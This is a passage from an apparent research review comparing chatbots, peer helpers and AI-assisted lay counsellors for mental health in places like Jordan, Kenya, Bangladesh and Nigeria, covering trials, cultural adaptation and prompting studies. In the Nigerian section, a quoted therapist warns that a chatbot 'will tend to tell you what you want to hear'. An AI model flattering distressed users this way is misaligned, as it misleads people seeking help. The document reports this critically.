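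To find out whether people felt better, the researchers searched conversations for phrases such as "thanks, I feel better now". Conversations started by Indians had more Indian participants when they included such a phrase (10.5 times the baseline) than when they didn't (6.9 times). This is only a correlation. People with milder problems, or with friends on the platform, might attract more replies from their own country and also recover sooner.

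The phrases may also be a poor measure of relief across cultures. They appeared in only 295 of about 25,800 conversations started by Indians, or 1%, but in 30% of conversations by other users in the study. Indians are unlikely to have felt better so much less often. The researchers may have selected the two samples differently, or Indian users may express relief in other words, a problem that Pendse and colleagues acknowledge.

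One proposal is for platforms to recommend helpers from a user's own background. This could be useful as an option, but someone hiding distress from her own community may prefer a stranger on another continent.

Everywhere, 35% to 44% of active users' posts started a new conversation at first, and the rest were replies to other people. By the fortieth post, only 6% to 8% started one. People who came for help had largely become helpers, a role a chatbot can't give them because it has no troubles of its own for them to help with.

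### AI in place of the peer

*AI Versus Human-Delivered Online Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Anxiety Symptoms* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared a chatbot with peer counsellors. The researchers randomly assigned 90 young adults in China with mild to severe anxiety to four weeks of CBT by text message with either a chatbot or a peer counsellor, or to no treatment. The counsellors were ten psychology and psychiatry students who had trained for three months. The researchers told participants in both treatment groups that their therapist was an AI.

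Anxiety fell in both treatment groups, but neither did significantly better than the group without treatment. Among people who completed the study, the peer counsellors seemed to have some effect. The chatbot's users felt they had benefited less. Interviews suggest this was because participants found the human counsellors more flexible, personal and emotionally supportive, though they valued the chatbot for being accessible and consistent. Everyone believed they were talking to an AI, so prejudice against machines can't explain this preference.

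The trial is weak evidence against today's chatbots. It used GPT-3.5, a model that was already old in 2024, and had only 30 people per group, too few to detect a small benefit. The analysis also covers a subsample that the researchers chose after collecting the data. They say they set the selection criteria in April 2024, but they date the trial to August to October 2024.

The design also removed some of the benefits of each kind of help. Participants could use the chatbot only at scheduled times, so they couldn't turn to it whenever they needed help. They also didn't know that their counsellor was another student, and much of the value of peer support comes from knowing that the helper is a peer.

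### AI advice for the helper

An AI system can also advise the human helper, who decides what to say. Sharma and colleagues (2023) used TalkLife to trial HAILEY, a tool that suggested how peer supporters could make their draft replies more empathic. In *Can LLM-Simulated Practice and Feedback Upskill Human Counselors?*, Louie, Shah and colleagues (2025) call such tools promising but say they typically fail because suggestions during a conversation can distract helpers and make them dependent on the tool, and some learners do worse once they lose it.

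*Enhancing Mental Health Counseling Support in Bangladesh using Culturally-Grounded Knowledge* (Hasan, SP and colleagues, 2026) reports progress on an AI assistant for para-counsellors, lay helpers with a few weeks' training who usually see a client four to six times. The team started with 402 clients' records from the Sajida Foundation, a Bangladeshi non-profit, and ended with 69 cases that specialists had checked and stripped of names and places.

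The researchers compared two ways of giving this knowledge to a language model. In the first, software finds up to three passages from similar cases and adds them to the model's instructions. In the second, the model receives parts of a map that para-counsellors, clinicians and people with experience of mental illness helped to design. The map has 308 items and 642 links, which connect causes of poverty, such as a sudden large expense, to consequences such as long-term stress and remedies such as an emergency fund. An assistant with this map could remind a para-counsellor to ask about a client's loan as well as their sleeplessness.

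Specialists and people with experience of mental illness rated the advice from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). With the map, the average rating improved for all four models:

| Model | With similar cases | With the map |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.5 | 1.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.3 | 1.9 |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 3.3 | 2.4 |

Hasan and colleagues conclude that expert knowledge mattered more than the choice of model. Their figures don't quite support this, because Gemma with the map still did slightly worse than Llama or GPT-4.1 without it. The study also seems to have had very few raters, since every category rating in the first comparison is a whole or half number. The advice remained weakest on the client's family, money and surroundings. This gap is serious because a para-counsellor with little training may need the most help when a client's husband or moneylender is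 part of the problem.

Nobody has yet shown that this advice helps clients. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Syed Ishtiaque Ahmed leads project pioneering culturally grounded AI* describes the University of Toronto team's plans to build and test the assistant over two years with the Sajida Foundation and mPower, a Bangladeshi social enterprise. The Wellcome Trust, a British health charity, has given the team $1.8 million for the work. Para-counsellors would use the assistant to prepare for sessions, make sense of what clients told them and think about next steps. It would never talk to clients, and the para-counsellor would review every suggestion before using it.

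Using the assistant mainly between sessions should avoid some of the distraction that live suggestions cause. Having para-counsellors review every suggestion is a limited safeguard, because they get little supervision and someone with a month's training may not recognise bad advice that is stated confidently. A good test would include some wrong suggestions and count how often para-counsellors reject them.

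The institute describes the project as "poised to become one of the first" AI mental health interventions designed for the Global South. Others already exist, including the Butabika call centre project in Uganda and a tool for supervising lay helpers in Kenya.

### AI for training and supervision

AI can also support helpers before or after they meet a client. Louie and colleagues built CARE, in which novice counsellors practise by text with an AI patient. They randomly assigned 94 novices to practise with or without AI feedback on their replies in a single 75-minute session.

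The novices who received feedback got better at asking questions and at reflecting back what the patient had said, with effect sizes of 0.32 to 0.39. Empathy fell by 0.52 among those who only practised, and they finished 0.72 behind the feedback group. Louie and colleagues think this happened because the AI patients responded in much the same way whether or not a reply showed empathy. The patients were sceptical of advice, so novices did learn to give less of it. A simulated patient based on the wrong culture could teach worse habits, for example by always welcoming advice to confront a parent.

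The novices talked only to simulated patients, and software scored their skills, so the study can't show that real clients would notice a difference. Wellcome's *Bridging the Treatment Gap with AI-Enhanced Supervision (BRIDGE-AI)* describes another project that Wellcome funds, with a tool that would give feedback to primary care counsellors in the Global South and a pilot trial that would measure patients' outcomes as well as counsellors' performance.

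In Kenya, the Shamiri Institute has tested AI supervision with lay helpers in schools. The helpers, aged about 18 to 23, run four weekly group sessions for secondary school students on topics such as gratitude and personal values. Each supervisor oversees about ten helpers and doesn't have time to listen to every session in full. *Automated Fidelity Monitoring of Lay-Delivered Mental Health Interventions Using Large Language Models* (Lilan, 2026) describes shamiriAI, which transcribes recordings, removes names and asks Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to rate each session from 1 to 7 in six areas. The supervisor receives a report and decides what to tell the helper.

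Students and helpers mix English, Kiswahili and Sheng, a Kenyan urban slang, and they often meet in noisy halls or outdoors. The system's transcripts had a word error rate of 34%, which Lilan describes as good for such recordings. The researchers compared the system's ratings of 52 sessions with the average rating from two human supervisors.

| Area | AI average | Human average | Sessions within one point |
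|---|---|---|---|
| Required content | 3.23 | 6.14 | 6% |
| Right topic and activities | 5.54 | 5.82 | 79% |
| Thoroughness | 4.81 | 5.78 | 40% |
| Clarity | 4.50 | 5.89 | 40% |
| Group-leading skill | 6.46 | 5.87 | 71% |
| Keeping to the manual | 6.31 | 6.08 | 73% |

The study measured agreement between the AI's and the supervisors' ratings mainly by intraclass correlation, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 means the AI's rating is almost no help in predicting the supervisors'. The correlations ranged from −0.06 to 0.20. On a secondary measure, however, Lilan reports "substantial agreement" in three of the areas, higher than the agreement between two human supervisors.

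These results are compatible because the supervisors gave nearly every session a high score. A machine that rated every session 6 would usually be within a point of them, but its ratings wouldn't help a supervisor identify which helper was struggling, which is the purpose of supervision. The low intraclass correlation is therefore the more important result. The supervisors' scoring may partly explain it, because they agreed with each other only moderately and may have been too generous.

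Required content, where the gap was large, includes telling students when the helper would have to break confidentiality. Lilan attributes the gap to how the model interpreted the rating scale, but a poor transcript could also have left out something the helper said. Supervisors who trusted the system might criticise helpers for omissions that never happened. Lilan and colleagues plan a randomised trial of whether AI-assisted supervision improves helpers' skills or students' mental health, neither of which this pilot measured.

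### Services that combine chatbots and people

Some services offer both a chatbot and access to human therapists. Eruchie founded the Nigerian company FriendnPal in 2023. Its platform, OurPadi, has a text and voice chatbot, mood tracking, online forums and human therapists. According to AfricaNewsAnalysis, the AI looks for signs that a user needs more help, and the company focuses on the stresses behind mental illness rather than on diagnosis. SereniMind, another Nigerian service, dates from 2024 and combines a chatbot with a directory of therapists (Whitehead, 2026, *Nigeria's SereniMind Combines AI Chatbot and Therapist Directory*).

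There appear to be no published trials of either service. A link to a therapist is of limited use where clinicians are scarce. AfricaNewsAnalysis cites a 2021 estimate of fewer than 300 psychiatrists for more than 190 million Nigerians. In the same article, therapist Fidelis Kor warns that a chatbot "will tend to tell you what you want to hear". A forum or a therapist may counter this tendency, but only for users who turn to them as well as the chatbot.

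Lay helpers could provide human support where therapists are scarce. WHO's STARS programme adds support calls to a scripted chatbot. In *A Conversational Agent (PracticePal)*, Agrawal, Monteiro and colleagues (2025) pilot-tested a chatbot in rural India that supports a brief treatment for depression. *Peer Mentor Training and Supervision for a Digital Adolescent Depression Treatment* evaluated young mentors who help adolescents through a digital programme in South Africa and Uganda. The mentors followed the programme moderately well, but the researchers have yet to determine whether they improve the adolescents' mental health.

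### The case for each kind of help

The best-tested claim for human helpers is that they reduce symptoms. Several randomised trials support it, although the Friendship Bench trial among people with HIV does not. There is much less evidence that human helpers do better than a chatbot. Huang and colleagues found that people felt more helped by human counsellors, but found no clear difference in anxiety.

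Supporters of human help also point to trust, accountability and links to local services. These arguments are plausible but mostly untested. A para-counsellor can refer a client to a psychologist, and a Shamiri helper can refer a student in danger to a supervisor and then to a clinician. All of these people can be held accountable. None of the trials described here measured how much these links contribute, or whether people trust a neighbour more than a chatbot.

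The strongest argument for the chatbot is privacy from other people. Anyone passing the clinic can see who is sitting on the bench, and the helper may know the client's in-laws. But the survey of Indian students can't show that people would tell a chatbot more. Using AI to assist a human helper could reduce privacy, because shamiriAI needs a recording, while a conversation on a bench would leave none.

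A chatbot is also available at night, when the clinic is closed, and so are peers on TalkLife if some of them live in other time zones. No trial described here tested whether help at night makes a difference, and Huang and colleagues' schedule did not allow for such a test.

Shamiri pays a helper about $12 for an hour's session with 6 to 15 students, or $0.80 to $2 per student, before training and supervision. A chatbot could cost less per conversation, but checking its replies, keeping a list of local helplines and having people ready to take over in a crisis would add to the cost. A fair comparison would include all these costs and divide the total by the number of people who get better rather than the number of conversations.

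## Adapting a scripted chatbot: the WHO programme in Jordan

The WHO chatbot STARS (Scalable Technology for Adolescents and Youth to Reduce Stress) combines a fixed script with phone calls from lay helpers. Its developers have published most of their work on it, from interviews with teenagers in Asia, South Africa and Jamaica to a randomised trial with 344 young adults in Jordan. They also describe user requests that they could not or did not meet.

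### Eight domains of adaptation

Developers who adapt a psychological programme often work from the Ecological Validity Model, a checklist of eight domains that Bernal and colleagues proposed in 1995 with Hispanic patients in mind. The table explains the domains, roughly as *The Cultural Adaptation of Step-by-Step* defines them, with an example of each from STARS. (Step-by-Step is another WHO digital programme, which researchers adapted for young adults in China.)

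| Domain | What it covers | Example from STARS in Jordan |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Wording that users find natural | Messages in the informal Arabic of young people's texts |
| Persons | Who gives the help, and how similar they seem to the user | A guide who sounds like a trusted friend |
| Metaphors | Symbols and images that a group shares | The name Salam, a greeting that means "peace" |
| Content | Knowledge of local customs, values and daily life | A character who can't find work |
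| Concepts | How the programme explains the problem | "Stress" and "emotions" in place of a diagnosis |
| Goals | What the user and the programme are working towards | A choice of goals for learning, relationships or mood |
| Methods | Techniques and ways of teaching them | Practice in advising a fictional character |
| Context | Social and economic circumstances | A website with a login, because people share phones |

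Developers can use the model as a reminder of what to consider, but not to decide how much to change. In the earlier exercise about a guilty daughter, renaming Emily as Amina would be a change to persons, and asking whether Amina should put herself first would be a change to goals. A team could make one small change in every domain and still produce a poor tool.

Adaptation is probably more important for a chatbot than for a therapist. The reason given in *Cultural Adaptation of Minimally Guided Interventions for Common Mental Disorders* is that with little or no human contact, nobody is there to supply the cultural knowledge the programme lacks. A scripted chatbot gives everyone the same example, even when a therapist in Amman would see that it had puzzled the client and think of another.

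Changing one domain can also cause problems in another. According to *Cultural and Contextual Adaptation of Digital Health Interventions*, people in Chinese focus groups thought Step-by-Step would do better if presented as a tool for managing stress or improving academic performance than as a mental health programme. Such a label avoids stigma, but it may attract students who mainly want better marks and will stop using it if their marks don't improve.

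### Designing with adolescents in five places

Human-centred design works in repeated rounds, in which designers study the people who will use a product, show them rough versions and revise these in response. *The development of a World Health Organization transdiagnostic chatbot intervention* (Keyan, Hall and colleagues, 2025) describes how WHO did this with 236 adolescents aged 15 to 18: 66 in the West Bank and Gaza, 59 in Pakistan, 42 in South Africa, 36 in Jamaica and 33 in Nepal. The team also consulted parents, teachers, counsellors and health workers. The team had not decided beforehand whether to build an app, a website or a chatbot.

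The work had three stages:

1. The researchers asked adolescents about their daily lives, their troubles, how they coped and what they used phones for.
2. They turned the answers into fictional people and asked adolescents and adults whether these seemed true to life. A profile might describe a 16-year-old student who shares a bedroom with their mother and two sisters, shares a phone with the sisters, and worries that others will find out how they feel.
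3. They made rough versions of exercises as chats, videos, audio recordings and written pages, tried them out with 121 adolescents, and revised them over several rounds.

The adolescents clearly preferred a chatbot and disliked long written explanations. They wanted sessions of 5 to 10 minutes that included stories, such as one about someone who uses deep breathing before an exam. They also liked choosing which character to follow and suggesting what the character should do next. Keyan and colleagues report these preferences for all five places together, so a reader can't tell whether adolescents in Kathmandu and Kingston wanted different things.

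The adolescents had less influence on the therapy itself. WHO drew the techniques from published research and the advice of nine experts, and the adolescents then said which exercises they found useful. WHO therefore adapted the way CBT reaches people without asking whether CBT was what they needed. Joseph's objection that adaptation takes a Western therapy as given applies to STARS too, even though hundreds of people helped design it.

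In South Africa, 26 adolescents tested the first full version over three rounds. Its chatbot, Chommie, wrote like a trusted older friend, and the adolescents found it friendly and felt it understood teenagers. They thought some characters needed to be more specific and realistic. They also found that choosing from ready-made replies was restrictive and interrupted the conversation, and they wanted to type their own.

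### What changed for Jordan

WHO planned to test this version in Jordanian schools, but the Covid-19 pandemic prevented it. The team turned instead to people aged 18 to 21 living in urban areas, so it had to adapt STARS to a new country and an older age group at the same time.

After translating the script into Arabic, the researchers asked seven young adults, along with community members and psychology experts, whether it was clear, relevant and acceptable. They deliberately included passages they expected to work badly, such as one about swimming and stories about school, and asked for alternatives. Another 18 young adults discussed their routines, troubles and use of technology in two focus groups, one for men and one for women. Eight more reviewed the revised script. Of the 33 young adults who took part, only 15 seem to have reviewed the script itself.

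In *Evaluation of a Guided Chatbot Intervention for Young People in Jordan* (2025), de Graaff, Habashneh and colleagues explain that the team renamed the chatbot Salam because the word is gender-neutral, is used as a greeting and means peace. The young adults asked for a more mature tone with fewer emojis, and some wanted a guide who seemed learned or wise, such as a family friend. The characters in the revised stories struggle with unemployment, money, their studies and conflict with people close to them.

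The young adults also wanted the lesson on emotions to link stress to physical signs such as headaches, which could help users who first notice distress in their bodies. They said it reduced stigma to hear that stress can be useful when people manage it well. They wanted more practice, so the team added a "Helping session" in which the user advises a fictional character with a problem, such as self-critical thoughts. The session simulates, on a small scale, the helper's role that many people take up on TalkLife.

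Some of the most practical changes protect users' privacy. Akhtar, de Graaff and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Technology for Adolescents and Youth to Reduce Stress*, explain that the team built a website instead of an app because people might share devices, and a website could require a login every time. Each user also chooses a codeword, so that a helper who phones can check that the user has answered and not, for example, a brother.

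Many of these changes would suit 20-year-olds almost anywhere. The more mature tone reflects the users' age, and young adults in Spain also worry about finding work. The informal Arabic, the name and the directory of Jordanian services are more clearly local. The CBT techniques seem to have stayed the same.

### The ten lessons

The finished course has ten lessons. The trial's entry in the public registry ISRCTN, *Effectiveness of a guided mental health chatbot for youth living in Jordan* (2023), lists their titles, none of which mentions an illness.

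| Lesson | Title | What the user learns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Let's get started | How the course works and what is confidential |
| 2 | Emotions are not our enemies | Recognising emotions and signs of stress |
| 3–4 | Breathe to relax | Slow breathing, and using the five senses to stay calm |
| 5–6 | What we do can change how we feel | Planning small activities that improve mood |
| 7 | Managing problems | Breaking a problem into parts and acting on one |
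| 8–9 | Talking kindly to yourself | Noticing harsh thoughts and finding a more balanced view |
| 10 | Put your skills together | Planning for stress in the future |

In lesson 7 the user picks one of two characters, who may be short of money, out of work or in conflict with a partner. The user helps the character choose a small problem, break it into parts and pick one to work on. The character then asks someone they trust for ideas, thinks of some of their own and tries one. Afterwards the user applies the same steps to a problem in their own life. The method is close to the problem-solving on Zimbabwe's Friendship Bench. The lesson doesn't specify whom to ask for help, so users can decide whether to involve relatives such as their mothers.

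Lessons 8 and 9 are more typical of CBT. A character whose friend hasn't answered a text concludes that the friend doesn't like them. The lesson compares this habit to wearing "disaster glasses" and suggests questions for taking them off, such as whether the problem will still matter in a year.

Keyan and colleagues say that a lesson takes 15 to 20 minutes, and Akhtar and colleagues say 20 to 25. Both estimates are at least twice as long as most of the adolescents wanted. The extra time goes on videos, activities and repetition, which may help people learn but may also make them less likely to finish.

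### Why WHO chose a decision tree

WHO started work on STARS before language models were in wide public use, and it wanted to control what users read. Because the script is fixed, helpers know what each lesson contains when they phone users. Keyan and colleagues also mention the risk that a language model will give inconsistent or nonsensical replies.

Akhtar and colleagues also give portability as a reason for using a script, since an organisation can run it on existing messaging platforms without paying for its own app. WHO plans to publish the script openly if the pooled results of the Jordanian trial and one in Lithuania are positive. Keyan and colleagues suggest that developers could later use the script as training material for a language model.

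The drawback of the script is that users can say very little. They choose a character, a relaxation exercise and a reply, but Keyan and colleagues acknowledge that everyone ultimately gets the same content. In Jordan, two people who dropped out of the feasibility trial asked to write their own replies, as the South African adolescents had. De Graaff and colleagues answered that this wasn't feasible because software without machine learning can't interpret most of what people type.

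STARS accepts typed answers in a few places, for example when none of the listed goals suits the user. Staff in the main trial read these answers every day for signs of danger, such as suicidal thoughts or a harmful goal. If users could type freely throughout, staff would have far more to read, or the team would need a classifier, which would miss some people in danger.

### A small trial with modest use

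De Graaff and colleagues ran a feasibility trial, which tests whether a larger trial would be practical. They recruited 60 people with at least moderate distress and excluded anyone at imminent risk of suicide. Of the participants, 82% were women, 52% were Jordanian and 45% were Syrian. The researchers randomly assigned 30 people to STARS with five optional support calls and 30 to enhanced usual care.

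Enhanced usual care is whatever help people would get without the study, plus something the researchers add. Here they added a web page with basic information about emotions, a short story about a character, and a list of mental health services in Jordan. The page was much like lesson 2 of STARS. Jordan has about one psychiatrist per 100,000 people and one psychologist per 900,000, so for most participants usual care probably meant no psychological treatment.

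After eight weeks, 80% of the participants answered the final questionnaires, 25 from the STARS group and 23 from the other. The groups did not differ significantly on any measure. The trial was far too small to detect a moderate benefit, so this result is only weak evidence about whether STARS works.

Of the 30 people in the STARS group, 22 finished the first lesson, 12 the fifth and 10 the tenth and last. Most of those who stopped did so before finishing the fifth lesson. Only four people took all five calls, and the average call lasted about eight minutes instead of the planned fifteen.

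Two people stopped because they had wanted something else, such as a job. Others ran into software faults, found the course too simple or were under too much stress. Registration required an email address, which some young people don't normally use, and users who lost their internet connection had to start the lesson again.

One person left because they thought their helper might be able to read the chatbot conversations. Helpers in the main trial could in fact see users' mood ratings, chosen goals and typed answers, though not everything users selected.

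### The main trial

Between the two trials, the team set out to improve the chatbot within the limits of the software, write more detailed scripts for the calls, and give helpers more training and supervision. *A guided chatbot-based psychological intervention for psychologically distressed older adolescents* (Bryant, de Graaff and colleagues, 2026) reports the main trial, which compared STARS plus five weekly calls with enhanced usual care among 344 people aged 18 to 21. Three months after treatment, the effect sizes in favour of STARS were 0.70 for anxiety and 0.61 for depression. Users also reported less difficulty in daily life and greater wellbeing, and felt more able to pursue their goals. People with more severe symptoms benefited about as much as the rest.

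These are fairly large effects. The questionnaire gives an average score between 1 and 4, and the standard deviation for anxiety in the feasibility trial was 0.7. If scores in the main trial varied as much, an effect of 0.70 would be about half a point. That is equivalent to answering five of the ten anxiety questions one step lower, for example "a little" instead of "quite a bit".

People also used STARS much more in the main trial than in the first. The main trial's lesson figures come from *System-Level Tensions in Scaling Digital Mental Health* (Dardas, de Graaff and colleagues, 2026). The figure for calls comes from *Effectiveness of a self-help chatbot for conflict-affected youth* by Elrha, the British charity that funded the trial.

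| | Feasibility trial | Main trial |
|---|---|---|
| Participants in both groups | 60 | 344 |
| Average lessons completed, out of 10 | 4.5 | 7.4 |
| Completed at least seven lessons | 37% | 67% |
| Average calls taken, out of 5 | 1.9 | about 4 |

People completed an average of 7.4 lessons, with a standard deviation of 3.8, which is close to the largest possible for that average on a scale from 0 to 10. Most people must therefore have finished, or nearly finished, while a sizeable minority did very little. Elrha reports no adverse events.

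Retention, the share of participants who answer the later questionnaires, matters as much as completion here. The researchers expected to lose half their participants, so they recruited 344 when 172 would have been enough to detect an effect of 0.5. The abstract gives the three-month results without a retention rate. If many people in the STARS group stopped answering because they felt no better, the true effect could be smaller than 0.70. The analysis plan included a check on whether those who stayed and those who left had been similar at the start, but people who start out alike can respond differently to treatment.

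The design also favours STARS because participants filled in the questionnaires themselves and could tell whether they had received a web page or a course with phone calls, although the trial was registered as single-blind. As with the Friendship Bench, goodwill towards the helpers could explain some of the gap but probably not all of it, particularly three months later.

### What produced the improvement

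The trial compared a web page with a package that combined a CBT course, a chatbot to deliver it, phone calls and cultural adaptation. No group used an unadapted version, the chatbot without calls, or the calls without the chatbot. The trial therefore cannot show how much each part contributed to the effect of 0.70, and the adaptation might have made a large difference or none.

The calls may have helped users complete more lessons. In the main trial, users took about twice as many calls and completed more lessons. But the team had also revised other parts of the programme by then, and people who enjoy the lessons may be more willing to answer the phone.

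Programmes without regular calls often have very low completion rates. *A self-guided digital mental health intervention for Syrian refugees* reports trials of Step-by-Step in Germany and Sweden, where users got human help only if they asked for it. In Germany 13.7% of users completed four of the five sessions, and in Sweden 17.9% did. The users and the programme were different from those in STARS, so the comparison is loose. Completion can be low even with regular human support. In two studies of Step-by-Step in Lebanon, at least one of which tested a version with guidance from helpers, 19% and 32% of users finished, according to de Graaff and colleagues.

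The Jordanian trials provide no evidence on whether adaptation made the chatbot more effective. The team had an Arabic translation of the first version, with its school stories and original tone, and could in principle have tested it against the finished one. Such a trial would have been expensive. If adaptation added 0.2 to the effect size, researchers would need more than 500 people per group, before allowing for dropout, to detect it as reliably as the main trial could detect an effect of 0.5 with 86 per group.

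De Graaff and colleagues call for studies that separate the effects of STARS's components and compare the programme with something more demanding than a web page. Keyan and colleagues propose comparing five weekly calls with calls made only when a user needs one. This comparison would be especially useful to health services, because staff time is probably a large part of the cost of each additional user.

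### Obstacles to wider use in Jordan

Dardas and colleagues interviewed 21 people about what it would take to offer STARS outside a trial. Eight were users, half of whom had completed at least eight lessons. The others were four helpers, their clinical supervisor, and eight people from charities, government and universities.

Users liked the chatbot's privacy and the helpers' warmth. One woman who didn't finish the course still called joining it "one of the best choices I've made". Several people had taught the exercises to relatives or recommended the programme to friends. These accounts are encouraging, but the trial's own researchers conducted the interviews, and people who agree to an interview are probably more enthusiastic than those who dropped out after the first lesson.

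Some problems remained after the design work. One user who completed the course said it sometimes felt like talking to a machine. People also complained about grammatical errors in the chatbot's messages, despite many rounds of review. Informal Arabic has no standard spelling, so a spelling that looks friendly to one reader may look careless to another. Some participants shared a phone with their family. The login and codeword protect what a user has written, but they don't give her a private place to talk to a helper.

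Helpers found the fixed length of the calls awkward. One said that some people could talk for only seven or eight minutes, while others went on for more than 20 and were hard to cut off. At the planned length, five calls take an hour and a quarter of a helper's time per user. For 10,000 users that would be 12,500 hours, not counting training, supervision and unanswered calls. This is far less than a course of weekly therapy would take, but it still needs funding, and a cut in US aid had already forced one interviewee's organisation to reduce its staff.

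Users trusted the helpers because they seemed like equals, whereas people in institutions asked about qualifications and accountability. Anonymity made it easier for users to take part, but one woman said she would never let her child use a programme whose administrators were anonymous. Parents' trust would matter even more if WHO returned to its original plan and offered STARS to 15-year-olds.

Dardas and colleagues suggest that users could appear under pseudonyms while the service keeps their real identities in a separate encrypted file, which staff could open only in defined emergencies. This might reassure a parent, but it might also frighten a user who has attempted suicide, because Jordan punishes attempts in public places. The service would have to tell users who could open the file and whether the police could ask for it.

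The interviewees saw three ways to offer STARS more widely. The Ministry of Health could use it as a first step before more intensive care, which would connect users to clinicians. But the ministry is short of staff, and some interviewees thought it would need outside technical help. Charities could also offer the programme. They are closer to the people they serve and carry less stigma than a psychiatric service, but their funding is less secure. Young volunteers could introduce the programme to their friends, though an organisation would still have to run the software and supervise the volunteers. Dardas and colleagues expect that government, charities and universities would have to share the work. They did not interview parents or the ministry's frontline staff, whose cooperation any of these plans might need.

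## Adapting a language model: prompts, guidelines and training data

When young Jordanians disliked a passage in the STARS script, the team could rewrite it for every future user. A language model has no fixed script to edit, because it generates each reply when the message arrives. Two people with the same problem may get different advice, and so may one person who asks twice.

Xie, Zhai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Cultural Prompting Improves the Empathy and Cultural Responsiveness of GPT-Generated Therapy Responses* that the traditional method, in which experts and community members revise a text over several rounds, cannot be applied to language models. This claim is slightly too strong, because experts can still revise the instructions a model receives and judge samples of its replies.

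Developers have two main ways to influence a model's replies. They can write a system prompt, which is a set of instructions that the model receives before each conversation and that users don't normally see, or they can change the model itself by training it further on examples. A new prompt takes minutes to write, while training requires suitable conversations, which are scarce in most languages. The methods below are ordered from the shallowest, naming the user's culture, to the deepest, training on local data.

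### Naming the user's culture

Xie and colleagues tested the effect of adding one sentence to a prompt, telling the model to consider a family caregiver's Chinese background and use fitting language, values and ways of communicating. They worked with Chinese American organisations to collect 144 messages in Chinese of the kind such caregivers might send, and kept 45 with strong cultural content. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open model, answered each message with and without the added sentence. Then 36 Chinese Americans rated samples of the replies without knowing which were which.

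| Average rating (1–5) | GPT-4o | GPT-4o with the sentence | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-V3 with the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cultural relevance | 2.96 | 3.63 | 2.98 | 3.22 |
| Empathy | 3.52 | 3.94 | 3.39 | 3.41 |

GPT-4o's gains were statistically significant, but DeepSeek-V3's were not. Of the 36 raters, 19 liked GPT-4o with the extra sentence best. DeepSeek-V3 does better than GPT-4o on a test of factual knowledge in Chinese, so knowing facts about a culture doesn't seem to be enough. Xie and colleagues point out that they developed the rest of the prompt on GPT models, which may have put DeepSeek-V3 at a disadvantage.

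In one example, a caregiver faces a hard decision about their mother. Without the sentence, GPT-4o replied that it was normal to feel uncertain. With it, GPT-4o wrote, "Your sense of duty and filial piety are clear." That could comfort someone who regards caring for a parent as a duty. But a daughter who resents being the only one of four children to do it might feel that the chatbot was siding with her brothers.

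The messages were also chosen for their cultural content, so the extra sentence had more opportunity to affect the replies than it would with ordinary messages. Xie and colleagues cite research by Mukherjee and colleagues in which cultural prompts changed models' answers even to questions unrelated to culture, which suggests a kind of placebo effect. A good control would be a sentence of the same length that asked only for warmth and detail.

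### Guidelines and details from the message

Liu, Arnaout and colleagues (2025) compared naming a culture with more demanding ways of adapting a language model in *Tailored Emotional LLM-Supporter*. They built a dataset, CultureCare, from Reddit, where most people post under pseudonyms. They searched mental health forums for words like "Chinese" and forums about countries or religions for words like "depression". After removing posts that lacked personal distress or a cultural element, they had 462 of 9,160 posts: 110 labelled Arabic, 141 Chinese, 119 German and 92 Jewish.

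These labels refer to culture, not language, and 320 of the posts are entirely in English. Most of the Chinese material comes from people living in English-speaking countries. The dataset therefore represents people who discuss their background on an American website better than it represents people living in Egypt or China.

For each post, someone from the same culture marked the phrases that expressed distress and rated their intensity. They also marked "cultural signals", such as a religious concept or a remark about an extremely strict father. Three open models then replied to the posts. In the baseline condition, the prompt told the model to answer as a Reddit user. The researchers compared this with four strategies:

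1. Role-play: the model answers as a Reddit user from the poster's culture.
2. Guidelines: the prompt contains seven rules from a questionnaire that measures how well counsellors work across cultures. One rule is to see the problem in its cultural context.
3. Cultural details: the prompt lists the phrases that people marked in the post, with an explanation of each label.
4. Combination: the prompt includes the role, the marked phrases and four of the guidelines.

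OpenAI's o3-mini model scored the replies from 1 to 5. The table shows the average scores for cultural awareness.

| Strategy | Aya-Expanse-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 3.37 | 3.12 | 3.24 |
| Role-play | 3.51 | 3.26 | 3.61 |
| Guidelines | 3.69 | 3.30 | 3.49 |
| Cultural details | 3.59 | 3.34 | 3.44 |
| Combination | 4.16 | 3.53 | 3.77 |

Role-play raised Aya's score by 0.14, while the combination raised it by 0.79. Liu and colleagues conclude that role-play is less effective than guidelines or cultural details. Their figures support this for Aya and, by a very small margin, Qwen, but Llama's cultural score rose more with role-play than with guidelines or details.

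The combination didn't help every group. For the German posts, it raised Aya's cultural score from 2.54 to 3.44 but left Qwen's almost unchanged and slightly lowered Llama's. Qwen and Llama also scored lower on emotional support with the combination than with the guidelines alone. Small models may do some tasks worse when given many in one prompt.

### How far to trust the CultureCare scores

The guidelines overlap heavily with the marking scheme. The judge scored cultural awareness on three criteria: understanding the social and political system, knowing the poster's culture, and seeing the problem in its cultural context. All three come from the same questionnaire as the guidelines and appear almost word for word in the prompts for the guidelines and the combination. Some of the improvement may therefore come from telling the models what the judge would score.

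A reply can also earn credit for cultural knowledge by stating a stereotype. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a 17-year-old from Sudan with anger problems writes that stigma rules out therapy and that boxing might help. An adapted model tells him that men in Arab cultures are expected to be stoic, then suggests talking to a relative or friend he trusts. The suggestion is reasonable, but he probably already knows what people around him expect of men.

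As a partial check, two people from each culture chose the best replies from each of the three models, giving 12 model-culture pairs. For cultural awareness, they preferred the combination strategy in eight pairs and cultural details alone in the other four. They never preferred role-play alone or guidelines alone. This suggests that the details in a person's message matter more than the name of their culture, although two raters can't represent everyone from an Arab background.

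People marked those details by hand, which took about ten minutes per post, plus another five to seven for review. That is too slow for a live chatbot replying to someone in distress, so software would have to find the details instead. It could miss an idiom or treat a passing mention of church as a deep belief, and its mistakes would go straight into the prompt. Even correct details can cause errors. Varadarajan and colleagues found in CCBench that stating a persona's norms made some models worse at respecting the norms the persona rejected.

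Many messages would also contain few cultural details to mark. Liu and colleagues kept only posts with explicit cultural content, but the garment worker in Dhaka who types that she has a lot of tension and can't sleep mentions no religion, custom or family rule. A chatbot would have to ask her what was causing the tension. CultureCare tests only single replies, so it can't show whether a model would ask a good question or use the answer.

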